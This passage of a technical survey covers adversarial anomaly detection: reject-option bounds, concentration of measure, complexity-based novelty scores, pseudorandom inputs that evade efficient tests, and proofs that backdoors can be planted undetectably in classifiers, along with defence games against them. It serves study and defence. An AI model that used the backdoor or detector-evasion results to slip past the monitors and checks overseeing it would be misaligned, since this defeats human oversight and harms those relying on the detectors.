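ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2.

For α = 0 the bound is again the factor of two, and for α = 1 the reject option brings no advantage. The example of the line shows that no detector can beat the bound in the worst case. Suppose the attacker's radius is 8 and labels must be correct after any move of up to 2, so that α = 1/4 and ε′ = 5. The input 8 lies within 2 of 10, so the detector must label it B. It also lies within 8 of 0, so the detector must label it A or reject it. No detector can do both, just as no classifier is robust at radius 5.

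A practical method based on this idea rejects an input when nearby inputs get a different label. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the combined loss from errors and rejections by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods. A reject option is therefore useful, but most of its advantage under Tramèr's definition comes from being allowed to reject inputs that have barely changed.

### A detector that sees the test inputs first

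In *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023), Palumbo, Guo and colleagues use the step from classifier to detector to get a better guarantee. Their learner receives the unlabelled test inputs, including the perturbed ones, before it chooses a rule. The argument uses the point a third of the way from an original test input to its perturbed version. Suppose a classifier correctly labels everything within ε/3 of this point, and the detector rejects every input within ε/3 of the classifier's boundary. The perturbed input is at most 2ε/3 from the one-third point, so the point halfway between them is within ε/3 of both. If the detector accepts the perturbed input, the classifier must give it the same label as the halfway point, and that label is correct.

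If the classes are far enough apart for some classifier to be robust at radius 2ε, an earlier method that sees the test inputs but cannot reject any handles perturbations of ε, while a method that combines seeing the test inputs with rejection handles 3ε. The sample size in the combined method's bound grows in proportion to the VC dimension, whereas the bound for rejection alone grows exponentially with it. The combined method can fail, however, because the learner does not know where the original inputs were and so has to require a constant label around every possible one-third point. If no classifier satisfies this requirement, the method returns nothing.

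A practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, which Palumbo and colleagues compare with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same radius. Tramèr's comparison would instead use a classifier at 4/255. The best one had already reached 79% in 2021, so the gain is less impressive than it looks. This second comparison is rough, though, because Tramèr's theorem is about a detector that does not change with the test inputs.

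### Attacks that distance does not describe

The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which excludes some realistic attacks. An adversarial patch is a sticker that can change pixels in any way within a small area, and researchers usually measure its size by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. If an image has one 25-pixel patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, each change has size 25, but no single 50-pixel patch can produce both. A detector that stops every 50-pixel patch may therefore accept this image with a wrong label, so the proof fails for patch attacks.

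Palumbo and colleagues describe attacks by the set of inputs an attacker can reach, and part of the argument still holds under this description. If a detector withstands any two patches of a given size, we can build a classifier that withstands any single patch of that size by searching for an image that the detector accepts and that differs from the input by one patch. But two patches in arbitrary places are much harder to defend against than one patch of twice the area.

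Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, drop the distance limit and instead limit the computing power of both sides. They find that flagging a bad input and answering it correctly are equivalent for classification, but not for tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as writing text. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task where a defender can answer the attacker's inputs correctly but provably cannot detect them, so detection can be harder than answering correctly. In a revised version of the paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) explain why unique labels matter to their argument. Two correct labels must agree, so a disagreement between two models reveals an error, but two valid pieces of text can differ. They also note that Tramèr's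 reduction does not apply to their setting, in which the attacker may submit any input and the defender has limited computing power.

The theorem is trivially true for pure novelty detection, because a detector trained on normal data without class labels has only one label to give. If it accepts everything, every normal input keeps its correct label at any radius, so the robust risk is zero. The theorem does constrain a novelty detector that protects a classifier from altered versions of normal inputs. It does not cover anomalies that did not start as normal inputs, like the −1,000 on the line. For those, the relevant measure is how far the anomaly has to move before the detector accepts it.

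## How far an anomaly must move to pass undetected

If a detector misses 5% of the anomalies from some source, an attacker whose anomaly is among the other 95% has to move it into the region the detector misses. In high dimensions this change can be small, because under many distributions a region that holds even 5% of the probability lies close to almost every point. This effect is called concentration of measure.

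### The Gaussian case

Suppose an anomaly is a list of 3,072 independent numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution, one for each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Its Euclidean length is typically about √3,072, or 55. Suppose also that the detector misses only the anomalies whose first number is above 1.645, or 5% of them. An attacker with any other anomaly only has to raise its first number to just above 1.645. Half of all anomalies start above 0, so they need to move at most about 1.645. And 95% start above −1.645, so they need to move at most about 3.29, or 6% of a typical anomaly's length.

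No detector with the same miss rate does better. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extend to other Gaussians and metrics, gives the smallest possible neighbourhood of a region. If the detector misses a share m of the anomalies, then the share that lies within distance ε of a missed one is at least

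Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number is below z. A half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, reaches this minimum. Other shapes are usually worse for the defender. If the detector instead misses the shortest 5% of anomalies, those with a length below 54.3, a move of 2.3 is enough for 95% of anomalies, because 95% of them are shorter than 56.6.

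Catching more anomalies helps surprisingly little:

| Share of anomalies missed | Distance within which half can evade | Distance within which 95% can evade | The latter as a share of typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 3.29 | 5.9% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.97 | 7.2% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 5.36 | 9.7% |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 6.40 | 11.5% |

The distances in the middle columns do not depend on the number of dimensions, but the typical length of an anomaly grows as the square root of that number. In ten dimensions, a typical anomaly has a length of about 3.2, so a move of 3.29 would change it completely.

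The same argument applies in reverse to false alarms. If normal data follow the Gaussian and the false-positive rate is 5%, then 95% of normal inputs lie within 3.29 of an input that the detector flags. The distance is even shorter for the density detector from the earlier example with 10,000 numbers, which flags vectors longer than about 101.2. Since 95% of normal inputs are longer than 98.8, stretching them by 2.4% is enough to get them flagged. The argument requires that the detector flag some normal inputs, and designers usually choose a threshold that does.

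### Theorems for other distributions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied points spread evenly over two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained to tell the spheres apart made no errors on 20 million test points. A gradient search along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. If the inner sphere represents normal data, these errors are false alarms. They proved that, for any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n in n dimensions. At 99% accuracy and n = 500, this is about 0.10. The networks whose error rates they could measure came close to this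 limit.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalized the argument to any concentrated distribution. Its concentration function α(b) is the largest probability that can lie farther than b from a region holding at least half the probability. For the standard Gaussian, α(1.645) is 5%.

Suppose that a detector misses a share m of the anomalies, with m greater than α(b), and consider the anomalies farther than b from every missed one. If these made up half of the probability or more, all but α(b) of the total would lie within b of them. Since m is greater than α(b), at least one missed anomaly would also lie within b of them, which is a contradiction. More than half of the anomalies therefore lie within b of a missed one. Because this region holds more than half of the probability, all but α(b′) of the anomalies lie within b′ of it, and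 so within b + b′ of a missed anomaly. In the Gaussian example, b and b′ are both 1.645. The "error" in the theorem can be any undesired event, so the theorem covers both misses and false alarms.

The result also covers inputs made of n independent attributes of any kind, if we measure distance by the number of attributes changed. If a detector misses 5% of anomalies, changing about 2.45·√n attributes is enough to get 95% of anomalies past it. That is 245 attributes (about 2.5%) when n is 10,000 and 25 attributes (25%) when n is 100.

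In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) treat images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Take a class whose density is nowhere more than U times the uniform density, and a classifier that gives this class at most half of the cube. The share of the class that is either misclassified or within straight-line distance ε of another label is at least

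1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

The original has 2π in the exponent, an error that a later paper corrects. For a class spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the share is 99.3%. For CIFAR-10 images, the diagonal of the cube is 55.

A novelty detector normally accepts far less than half of the cube, so the theorem applies to normal data and concerns false alarms. It does not cover misses, because the detector flags more than half of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues similarly note that a classifier allowed to answer "don't know" might avoid wrong labels, but an attacker could still easily push images into the "don't know" region.

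The result in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) requires only that each class satisfy a transport-cost inequality, which limits how far the distribution must be moved to turn it into another, relative to the KL divergence between them. Gaussians, uniform distributions on spheres, and distributions with strongly log-concave densities (those whose logarithm curves downward everywhere at least as sharply as that of some Gaussian) all satisfy it. If σ is the noise level in the inequality and the miss rate is 5%, then 95% of anomalies lie within 4.9σ of a missed one. This bound is looser than 3.29σ, but it holds for many more distributions.

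The distance an anomaly must move also depends on the metric. When the attacker may change every value by a small amount, the critical change per value cannot shrink as 1/√n for every detector, contrary to Dohmatob's claim. For a 5% miss rate and 3,072 dimensions, the claimed critical change is 0.044 standard deviations. But if the detector uses only the first value, changing every value by as much as 0.1 standard deviations raises the miss rate only to 6.1%. Prescott and colleagues prove that, for standard Gaussian data, a half-space that depends on a single coordinate is optimal under this metric.

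To apply the theorems to misses, we therefore have to know that the anomalies concentrate in the metric that limits the attacker, and that the detector misses more than a vanishingly small share of them. On the two spheres, a simpler network with unlimited training data learned a perfect boundary, so there were no errors to find. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same problem, with an error rate that shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

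However, an anomaly can evade any detector that accepts the whole inner sphere, even a perfect one, with a move of 0.3, because that is enough to take any point on the outer sphere to the inner one. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses bounds of this second type, which depend on how far apart the two distributions are and not on the detector's error rate.

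### Do real images concentrate?

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so researchers have tried to measure its concentration. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) looked for a region that holds a given share of the images and grows as little as possible when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to ε. They covered the dense clusters of images with boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the region. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a region with 5.9% of the images grew to 18.1%. A well-known classifier trained on perturbed images got 12.7% of images wrong without an attack and 53.0% with one. A region of similar size, with 14.2% of the images, grew to only 29.2%, so concentration could not account for the classifier's drop in accuracy.

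Prescott and colleagues repeated the search with half-spaces and found regions that grow much less:

| Data | Largest change per value | Share in the region | Share after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian, 784 numbers | 1 standard deviation | 5.2% | 26.4% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8/255 | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16/255 | 5.2% | 7.3% |
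| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.01 | 5.2% | 5.6% |

For the Gaussian, the exact concentration at a 5% share is 26.0%, while the box method had estimated 89.8%. The new estimates are probably much closer to the truth on images too, although the true concentration could be lower still.

If house numbers are the anomalies, a detector could therefore miss 5.2% of them before such an attack and only 5.6% after it. But the search ignores whether the region would make a useful detector. It favours directions in which the images vary a lot, so the best region may be something like the brightest 5% of images. A real detector also has to accept normal images, wherever they lie. The measurements rule out concentration as the reason detectors fail on these datasets, but they don't provide a working detector.

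In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a classifier can be robust at radius ε only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each class has its own region and these regions are more than 2ε apart, a robust classifier exists, which assigns every point within ε of a region to that region's class. The corresponding detector accepts every point within ε of the normal region, much like the union of balls that Garov and Chaudhuri use when there is a known gap.

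The newest measurements suggest that images do occupy tiny volumes. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) fitted boxes around classes of seed photographs, food photographs and AI-generated pictures. At 32 × 32 pixels, the average seed class had a volume of about e^(−0.80n), where n, the number of input dimensions, is 3,072. At 96 × 96 pixels, the exponent was −2.91n. These volumes are rough because computing them required at least 30,000 altered copies per class.

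With such volumes, U in Shafahi and colleagues' formula is so large that at 32 × 32 pixels the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, while two random points in the cube are only about 23 apart. The theorem is correct, but it gives no useful guarantee for a detector whose normal data are seed photographs.

Images also seem to vary in few independent directions. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) reports about 14 to 20 for two handwritten digits and 25 to 72 for photographs of koalas, depending on the method and on contrast normalization. For a Gaussian in 20 dimensions, the move of 3.29 is nearly three quarters of a typical sample's length. This is consistent with the results of Gilmer and colleagues, who searched for errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions and found none. An attacker can leave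 the directions in which natural images vary, and then their small number offers no protection.

In practice, attacks still get easier as images get larger. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked the same pictures at several resolutions, the typical change per pixel value needed to fool one network on 90% of the seed photographs fell from a third of a brightness level at 64 × 64 pixels to a tenth at 400 × 400. Extra pixels alone should not have this effect, because Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier withstands the same change per pixel when images are enlarged by repeating each pixel. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the images or the networks are the cause.

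### A Gaussian that the tester supplies

One form of the argument needs no assumption about images, because the tester creates the distribution and the inequality applies to it exactly. The tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the 3,072 values in a single anomaly. If 1% of the noisy copies pass the detector, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an input that passes, although the noise moved them about 55σ.

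*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies this bound to image classifiers. It also estimates how far the original image is from an error, assuming that the boundary is flat. In two examples, the estimates were 0.081 and 0.246, and an attack found errors at 0.159 and 0.189. The estimate is only approximate, but a designer can easily run the same test on a detector. If a noticeable share of noisy anomalies passes, much smaller deliberate changes will probably work too.

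### A nearby miss still has to be found

None of these bounds guarantees that an attacker can find the missed input. In the first example, the attacker has to know that only the first number matters. A move of 3.29 in a random direction changes that number by about 0.06 and raises the miss rate only from 5% to 5.03%. Gilmer and colleagues point out that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so they used 1,000 steps of gradient search.

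For some distributions, an efficient search exists. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that run in polynomial time whenever the share of errors is not negligible. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) notes that earlier results of this kind did not cover other distributions, or other metrics such as the largest change to any one value. In those cases, the difficulty of the search might still protect a detector even if almost every anomaly is close to an input the detector misses.

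## Limits that come from computing power

An attacker may lack the computing power to find a detector's mistakes, but detectors have limited computing power too. In principle, a single novelty score does almost as well as the best possible test against every source of anomalies that a short program can describe. No computer can calculate this score exactly, and if modern cryptography is sound, no efficient test can fully replace it.

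### A score for any pattern

Suppose that normal data are 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Every sequence has the same probability, 2^(−1000), so a density score cannot tell 1,000 heads in a row from an ordinary sequence. The heads look suspicious because a very short description covers them. The theory of algorithmic randomness, which Per Martin-Löf and Leonid Levin helped to found, turns this intuition into a novelty score. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's textbook *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* is the standard account. The score is

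s(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x).

P(x) is the probability of x in normal data. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. The best code for normal data uses −log₂ P(x) bits to describe x, so the score is the number of bits that the shortest program saves compared with that code.

A normal input scores k or more with probability at most 2^(−k). The proof requires a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. If we choose the bits of a program by tossing a coin, a given program of length L comes up with probability 2^(−L). No two programs can come up in the same series of tosses, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, and therefore so do the values of 2^(−K(x)) over all x. An input that scores k or more satisfies

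P(x) ≤ 2^(−k) · 2^(−K(x)).

Adding this up over all such inputs gives a total probability of at most 2^(−k).

A program that prints 1,000 heads might take 200 bits. The score is then at least 1,000 − 200 = 800, and a fair coin produces a score that high with probability at most 2^(−800). A designer who accepts a 5% false-positive rate can flag everything that scores 4.33 or more. That threshold also catches 1,000 tosses that alternate between heads and tails, and the first 1,000 binary digits of π. The score would also catch the all-ones vector, which passes the typicality test.

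The score also has a guarantee about detection. If a program can sample from an anomaly source Q, then K(x) is at most −log₂ Q(x) + c, where c is roughly the length of the sampling program. Therefore

s(x) ≥ log₂(Q(x)/P(x)) − c.

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the best possible score against Q, minus a constant. This is consistent with the earlier proof that no detector beats random flagging on average over all single-point sources. Nearly all single-point sources over 1,000 tosses always produce one particular irregular sequence, and each needs a sampling program about 1,000 bits long. That length cancels the whole advantage, so the score misses these sources.

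Strong optimization makes an input easier to catch with this score. Suppose that normal data are a million coin tosses, and an optimizer picks one sequence without using any randomness. If its program, including its objective, takes 100,000 bits, then those bits are enough to reproduce the sequence, so the score is at least about 900,000. Weak selection leaves a much smaller trace. The best of 512 normal inputs follows a distribution at most 512 times as dense as normal data at any point, so its score is 9 + k or more with probability at most 2^(−k). An opponent who only needs the first 20 tosses to be heads can leave the rest to chance, and the score will then rarely exceed 20 by much. The guarantee also weakens if the optimizer's program has to contain a large neural network, because the weights may take up more bits than the shorter description would otherwise save.

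No program can compute K for every input. If one could, another program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose K is greater than a million bits. If the program for K were 50,000 bits long, the second program would be only slightly longer, so the K of the string it printed would be far less than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

A designer can compress an input x to get an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity K(x). Using the compressed length in place of K(x) preserves the false-positive guarantee but lowers the detection rate, sometimes by a lot. The input-complexity score uses this substitution, and it did no better than chance on photographs of scenes. The guarantee also requires the true distribution P, and designers usually have only a model of it.

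### Pseudorandom anomalies

Compression programs find simple regularities. Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that better programs would come ever closer to the universal score. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute it, but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output as a randomly chosen one. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. As Quanta Magazine (2022) recounts, cryptographers showed five decades ago that a one-way function is all they need to build provably secure ciphers.

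Any one-way function can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. Every polynomial-time detector flags these strings at practically the same rate as truly random ones, which is its false-positive rate.

A generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings. A detector with unlimited time could list those strings and flag only them, which would catch every pseudorandom string with a false-positive rate of at most 2^(−999,872). The universal score also catches them, because the seed and the generator together make a short program. But a computer that tested 10^18 seeds per second would need about ten trillion years to test them all. If the generator is secure, no method is much faster.

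*Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States* (Cavalar, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) proves that one-way functions are the only obstacle of this kind. The tester is given the program that generates normal data and a batch of inputs. The opponent is any polynomial-time program that outputs a whole batch, and its inputs may depend on each other. The tester must accept normal batches and reject an opponent's batch if a randomly chosen input from it follows a distribution clearly different from that of normal data.

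If one-way functions do not exist, every normal source that an efficient program can sample has an efficient tester. If they do exist, no such source has an efficient tester once its entropy grows at least as fast as some power of the input length. Both results concern functions that are hard to reverse at infinitely many input lengths. The second holds because an opponent can run the program that generates normal data on pseudorandom bits instead of random ones. The output then follows a very different distribution, but no efficient tester can detect the difference. If the entropy is very low, an efficient tester exists without any assumption, because it can compare the batch with a list of the common outputs.

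A tester with unlimited time needs only a polynomial number of inputs, whether or not one-way functions exist. In earlier results, the tester needed about √(2^n) inputs of n bits each, or about 10^15 for 100-bit inputs, because those results covered opponents that no efficient program could simulate.

The tester that works if one-way functions do not exist is a version of the universal score. It builds on a test by Scott Aaronson, which accepts a batch if its Kolmogorov complexity is not much lower than −log₂ of its probability in normal data. Cavalar and colleagues replace Kolmogorov complexity with −log₂ of the probability that a random program prints the batch within a time limit. An efficient algorithm can estimate this probability well enough if there are no one-way functions.

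The theorem is less alarming for a designer than it looks, because the normal source could also have produced every input in the opponent's batch. It shows that an efficient tester cannot detect the change of source, but it does not show that anything harmful gets through. A pseudorandom input does harm mainly when the receiving system reacts to the hidden pattern, for instance because it holds the key. Researchers have applied related cryptographic arguments to language-model prompt filters that have less computing power than the models they protect.

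### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it misbehave on inputs carrying a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could keep a key for altering any application slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

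"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two theorems about a company that trains a classifier for someone else and hides a backdoor in it. The first covers testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no such tester without the key can feasibly find an input on which the original and altered versions differ. The second covers testers who see the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks with random features. Here the company follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. If certain lattice problems (finding short vectors in a regular grid of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor noticeably better than chance.

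A novelty detector is a binary classifier, so a bank that buys one faces the same risk of a hidden backdoor. Undetectable backdoors also limit proofs of robustness. If a training method has such a backdoor, then each robust classifier it produces has an indistinguishable counterpart in which a small perturbation can change the label of any input. An efficient procedure that sees only the finished network and never certifies the backdoored classifier must therefore nearly always refuse to certify the robust one too.

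Adding random noise to each input before classifying it can disable a backdoor if the designer knows how large the hidden changes are. But a company that knows about the noise can prepare a larger change.

### A game between attacker and defender

Finding a backdoor may be easier for a defender who also sees the input that triggers it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game:

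1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and a function f from a class F of yes/no functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from F that gives a different answer on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input from D, or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

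The defender sees a complete description of the function and can draw as many random inputs as it likes. Because the trigger is drawn from D, like any normal input, a novelty score computed from the input alone flags triggers no more often than it flags normal inputs. The defender has to compare the input with the function's behaviour on other inputs.

The trigger must be random. Suppose that each function in the class outputs "yes" on exactly one point. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that outputs "yes" on it and an f* that outputs "yes" on some other random point. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would see a function that outputs "yes" on one random point and an unrelated input on which the function outputs "no", so it could only guess.

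With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is about 1 − dε, up to a constant factor in front of dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. This probability never falls below one half, because the defender can guess.

The defender predicts the function's answer on the given input from its answers on random inputs, and raises the alarm if the real answer differs. A classical result gives a way to predict from m − 1 examples with an error of at most d/m. Let d = 10, ε = 1/100,000 and m = 1,000. If there is no backdoor, the prediction is wrong, and the alarm false, at most 1% of the time. If there is a backdoor, the chance that f and f* disagree on at least one of the 999 examples is at most about 1%. When they agree on all of them, the prediction differs from f's answer on the trigger at most 1% of the time. The defender is therefore wrong at most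 about 2% of the time. A majority vote over several larger samples reduces this to the order of dε, which is 0.01%.

No defender strategy does much better, because the attacker can take d points that the class can label in every possible way, label them at random, and then flip the trigger's label. The result is another random labelling, so it contains no evidence of the change.

A function that takes R bits to describe belongs to a class of at most 2^R functions, and the VC dimension of such a class is at most R. A defender with unlimited time therefore almost always wins if ε is far below 1/R, even for large circuits. Christiano and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails for polynomial-size circuits when the defender is limited to polynomial time, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that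 no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equally long programs with identical behaviour was the original. The winning strategy still exists but, like Tramèr's slow classifier, may take far too long to run.

Efficient defence is possible for every class that an efficient algorithm can learn from labelled examples, and for some classes where learning is harder. Decision trees, for example, have a fast defence when inputs are uniformly random strings of bits. A tree checks one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If the trees have at most 100 leaves and the defender flags any input whose leaf receives less than 1 in 10,000 of all inputs, the defender flags at most 1% of normal inputs.

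If the defender does not flag a trigger, its leaf in the altered tree receives at least 1 in 10,000 inputs, and with probability at least 99%, its leaf in the original tree does too. Each leaf fixes some of the bits, so at least 1 in 100 million inputs reach both leaves, and the two trees disagree on all of them. If ε is smaller than that, the attacker has broken the rules. The defence only runs the tree once, which takes much less work than learning it. The rarity of the leaf serves as a novelty score based on how the model processes the input.

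### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P equals NP, one-way functions cannot exist, because checking a proposed input only requires computing the function. Lance Fortnow explains that the question is still open in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog. He expects that P and NP differ but doesn't expect to live to see a proof.

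A stronger assumption fell in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables of a certain kind of logical formula can be set so that the formula is true. It held that the time required for n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. OpenAI disproved it with an algorithm whose running time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is 2 to a power of order

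n·log log n / √(log n),

times a polynomial. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another disproof, and a simpler one followed by late November, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported.

Every lower bound on computing time that assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has lost its support, although the bounds may still be true. One example is the claim that finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network of n people takes time exponential in n. Results that assume only that P differs from NP are unaffected, including the NP-hardness of finding a classifier's nearest error.

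The new algorithm doesn't rule out one-way functions, because they only have to resist polynomial-time algorithms and its running time grows faster than any polynomial. It is also a poor tool for reversing functions. To recover a 128-bit seed with it, an attacker would first write the generator as a formula, which adds variables for the steps of the computation. With 100,000 variables, the exponent in the new bound is about 100,000, ignoring its constant factor, while trying every seed takes only 2^128 attempts. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Szeider calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

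Some cryptographic results rely on a stronger assumption, that reversing a function takes at least 2^(n^c) time for some c above zero. The new algorithm does not refute this either. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch suggests replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) with an assumption of the same form.

The difficulty of the lattice problems behind the backdoors in simple networks came into question in August 2026, when a paper claimed a fast quantum algorithm that would have threatened some lattice-based cryptography. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) soon added that critical errors seemed to make the algorithm unworkable.

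Confidence in one-way functions rests largely on decades of failed attempts to break the candidates. Gasarch had cited the same kind of evidence for ETH and for two conjectures that there are no much faster algorithms for finding three numbers that sum to zero and for shortest paths. Both conjectures were also disproved that autumn, which is a reason for some caution about one-way functions. But the new algorithms improve the exponents only from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995, and breaking every one-way function would take a far larger advance. By the theorem of Cavalar and colleagues, such an advance would also give designers an efficient tester for every normal source they can simulate.

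## Guarantees against an opponent who chooses the test inputs

Cryptography can hide some anomalies from every efficient test, and an unrestricted search can find any input that a fixed detector wrongly accepts. Some guarantees still hold against an opponent who has unlimited computing power and knows how the detector works. Each guarantee either restricts the opponent or gives the designer an additional resource, such as randomness, access to the test inputs, or the option to abstain on some inputs.

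### Flagging at random

*Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2006) treats detection as a game between a designer and an opponent. The designer knows the distribution P of normal data exactly and assigns each input a probability of being flagged, keeping the false-positive rate at or below a set level. The opponent sees these probabilities and picks the distribution Q that anomalies are drawn from.

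If the opponent may pick any source, the earlier counting argument applies: at a 5% false-positive rate, a fixed rule catches nothing and a randomized one can guarantee only 5%. The designer can do better if Q must differ from P by at least Λ bits of KL divergence:

Σ q(x)·log₂(q(x)/p(x)) ≥ Λ.

Suppose normal data take one common value 90% of the time and ten rare values 1% of the time each. A source that always produces the common value is only 0.15 bits away from normal data, while one that always produces the same rare value is 6.6 bits away. With a 5% false-positive rate, a fixed rule can flag five of the rare values, and the opponent avoids detection by always sending one of the other five. A randomized rule with the same false-positive rate flags each rare value half the time. Against this rule, the opponent does best by mixing one rare value with as much of the common value as the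 distance requirement permits.

| Required distance | Detection rate of the best fixed rule | Detection rate of the best randomized rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% |
| 1 bit | 0% | 13% |
| 3 bits | 0% | 29% |
| 6 bits | 0% | 47% |

El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that the opponent never needs more than two values, so a linear program can find the best flagging probabilities, and that flagging the least probable values is the best fixed rule against this opponent. In their simulations with 50 possible values, randomized rules missed far fewer anomalies than fixed ones until the required distance became large, though both were nearly useless at small distances.

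Randomness helps less if the opponent can try again. An input that the detector flags half the time takes two attempts on average to get through, unless a flag has consequences, such as a blocked account. Designers never know P exactly, so these detection rates are upper limits for detectors that learn from samples. *Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010), a longer version of the work, extends the game to continuous inputs.

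### Rejecting what plausible rules dispute

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop the distance requirement. Their learner starts with n normal inputs that carry yes/no labels. One unknown rule determines the correct labels of both training and test inputs, and it belongs to a known class of VC dimension d. The learner then sees n unlabelled test inputs, which may come from anywhere, and may decline to answer some of them. The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

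1. Train a classifier h that fits all the training labels.
2. Among the rules in the class that also fit all the training labels, find the one that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The true rule also fits the training labels. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training input, because every rule it uses agrees with h on all the training inputs. Since the class has finite VC dimension, the algorithm also rejects few fresh normal inputs.

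The earlier example of one missing point shows how much the test inputs help. In that example, each rule flags a single point, and no learner that sees only normal data can guarantee much better results than accepting everything. Suppose Rejectron gets 10,000 normal inputs and 10,000 test inputs, 1,000 of which are copies of the anomalous point y. The rule that flags y fits the training data and disagrees with h on 10% of the test inputs, so Rejectron rejects y.

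Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers and the share of rejected normal inputs are both at most

√((2d/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ).

For d = 1, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the limit on each error is 5.4%. A designer can lower the limit on wrong answers to 1%, but this raises the limit on rejected normal inputs to about 29%.

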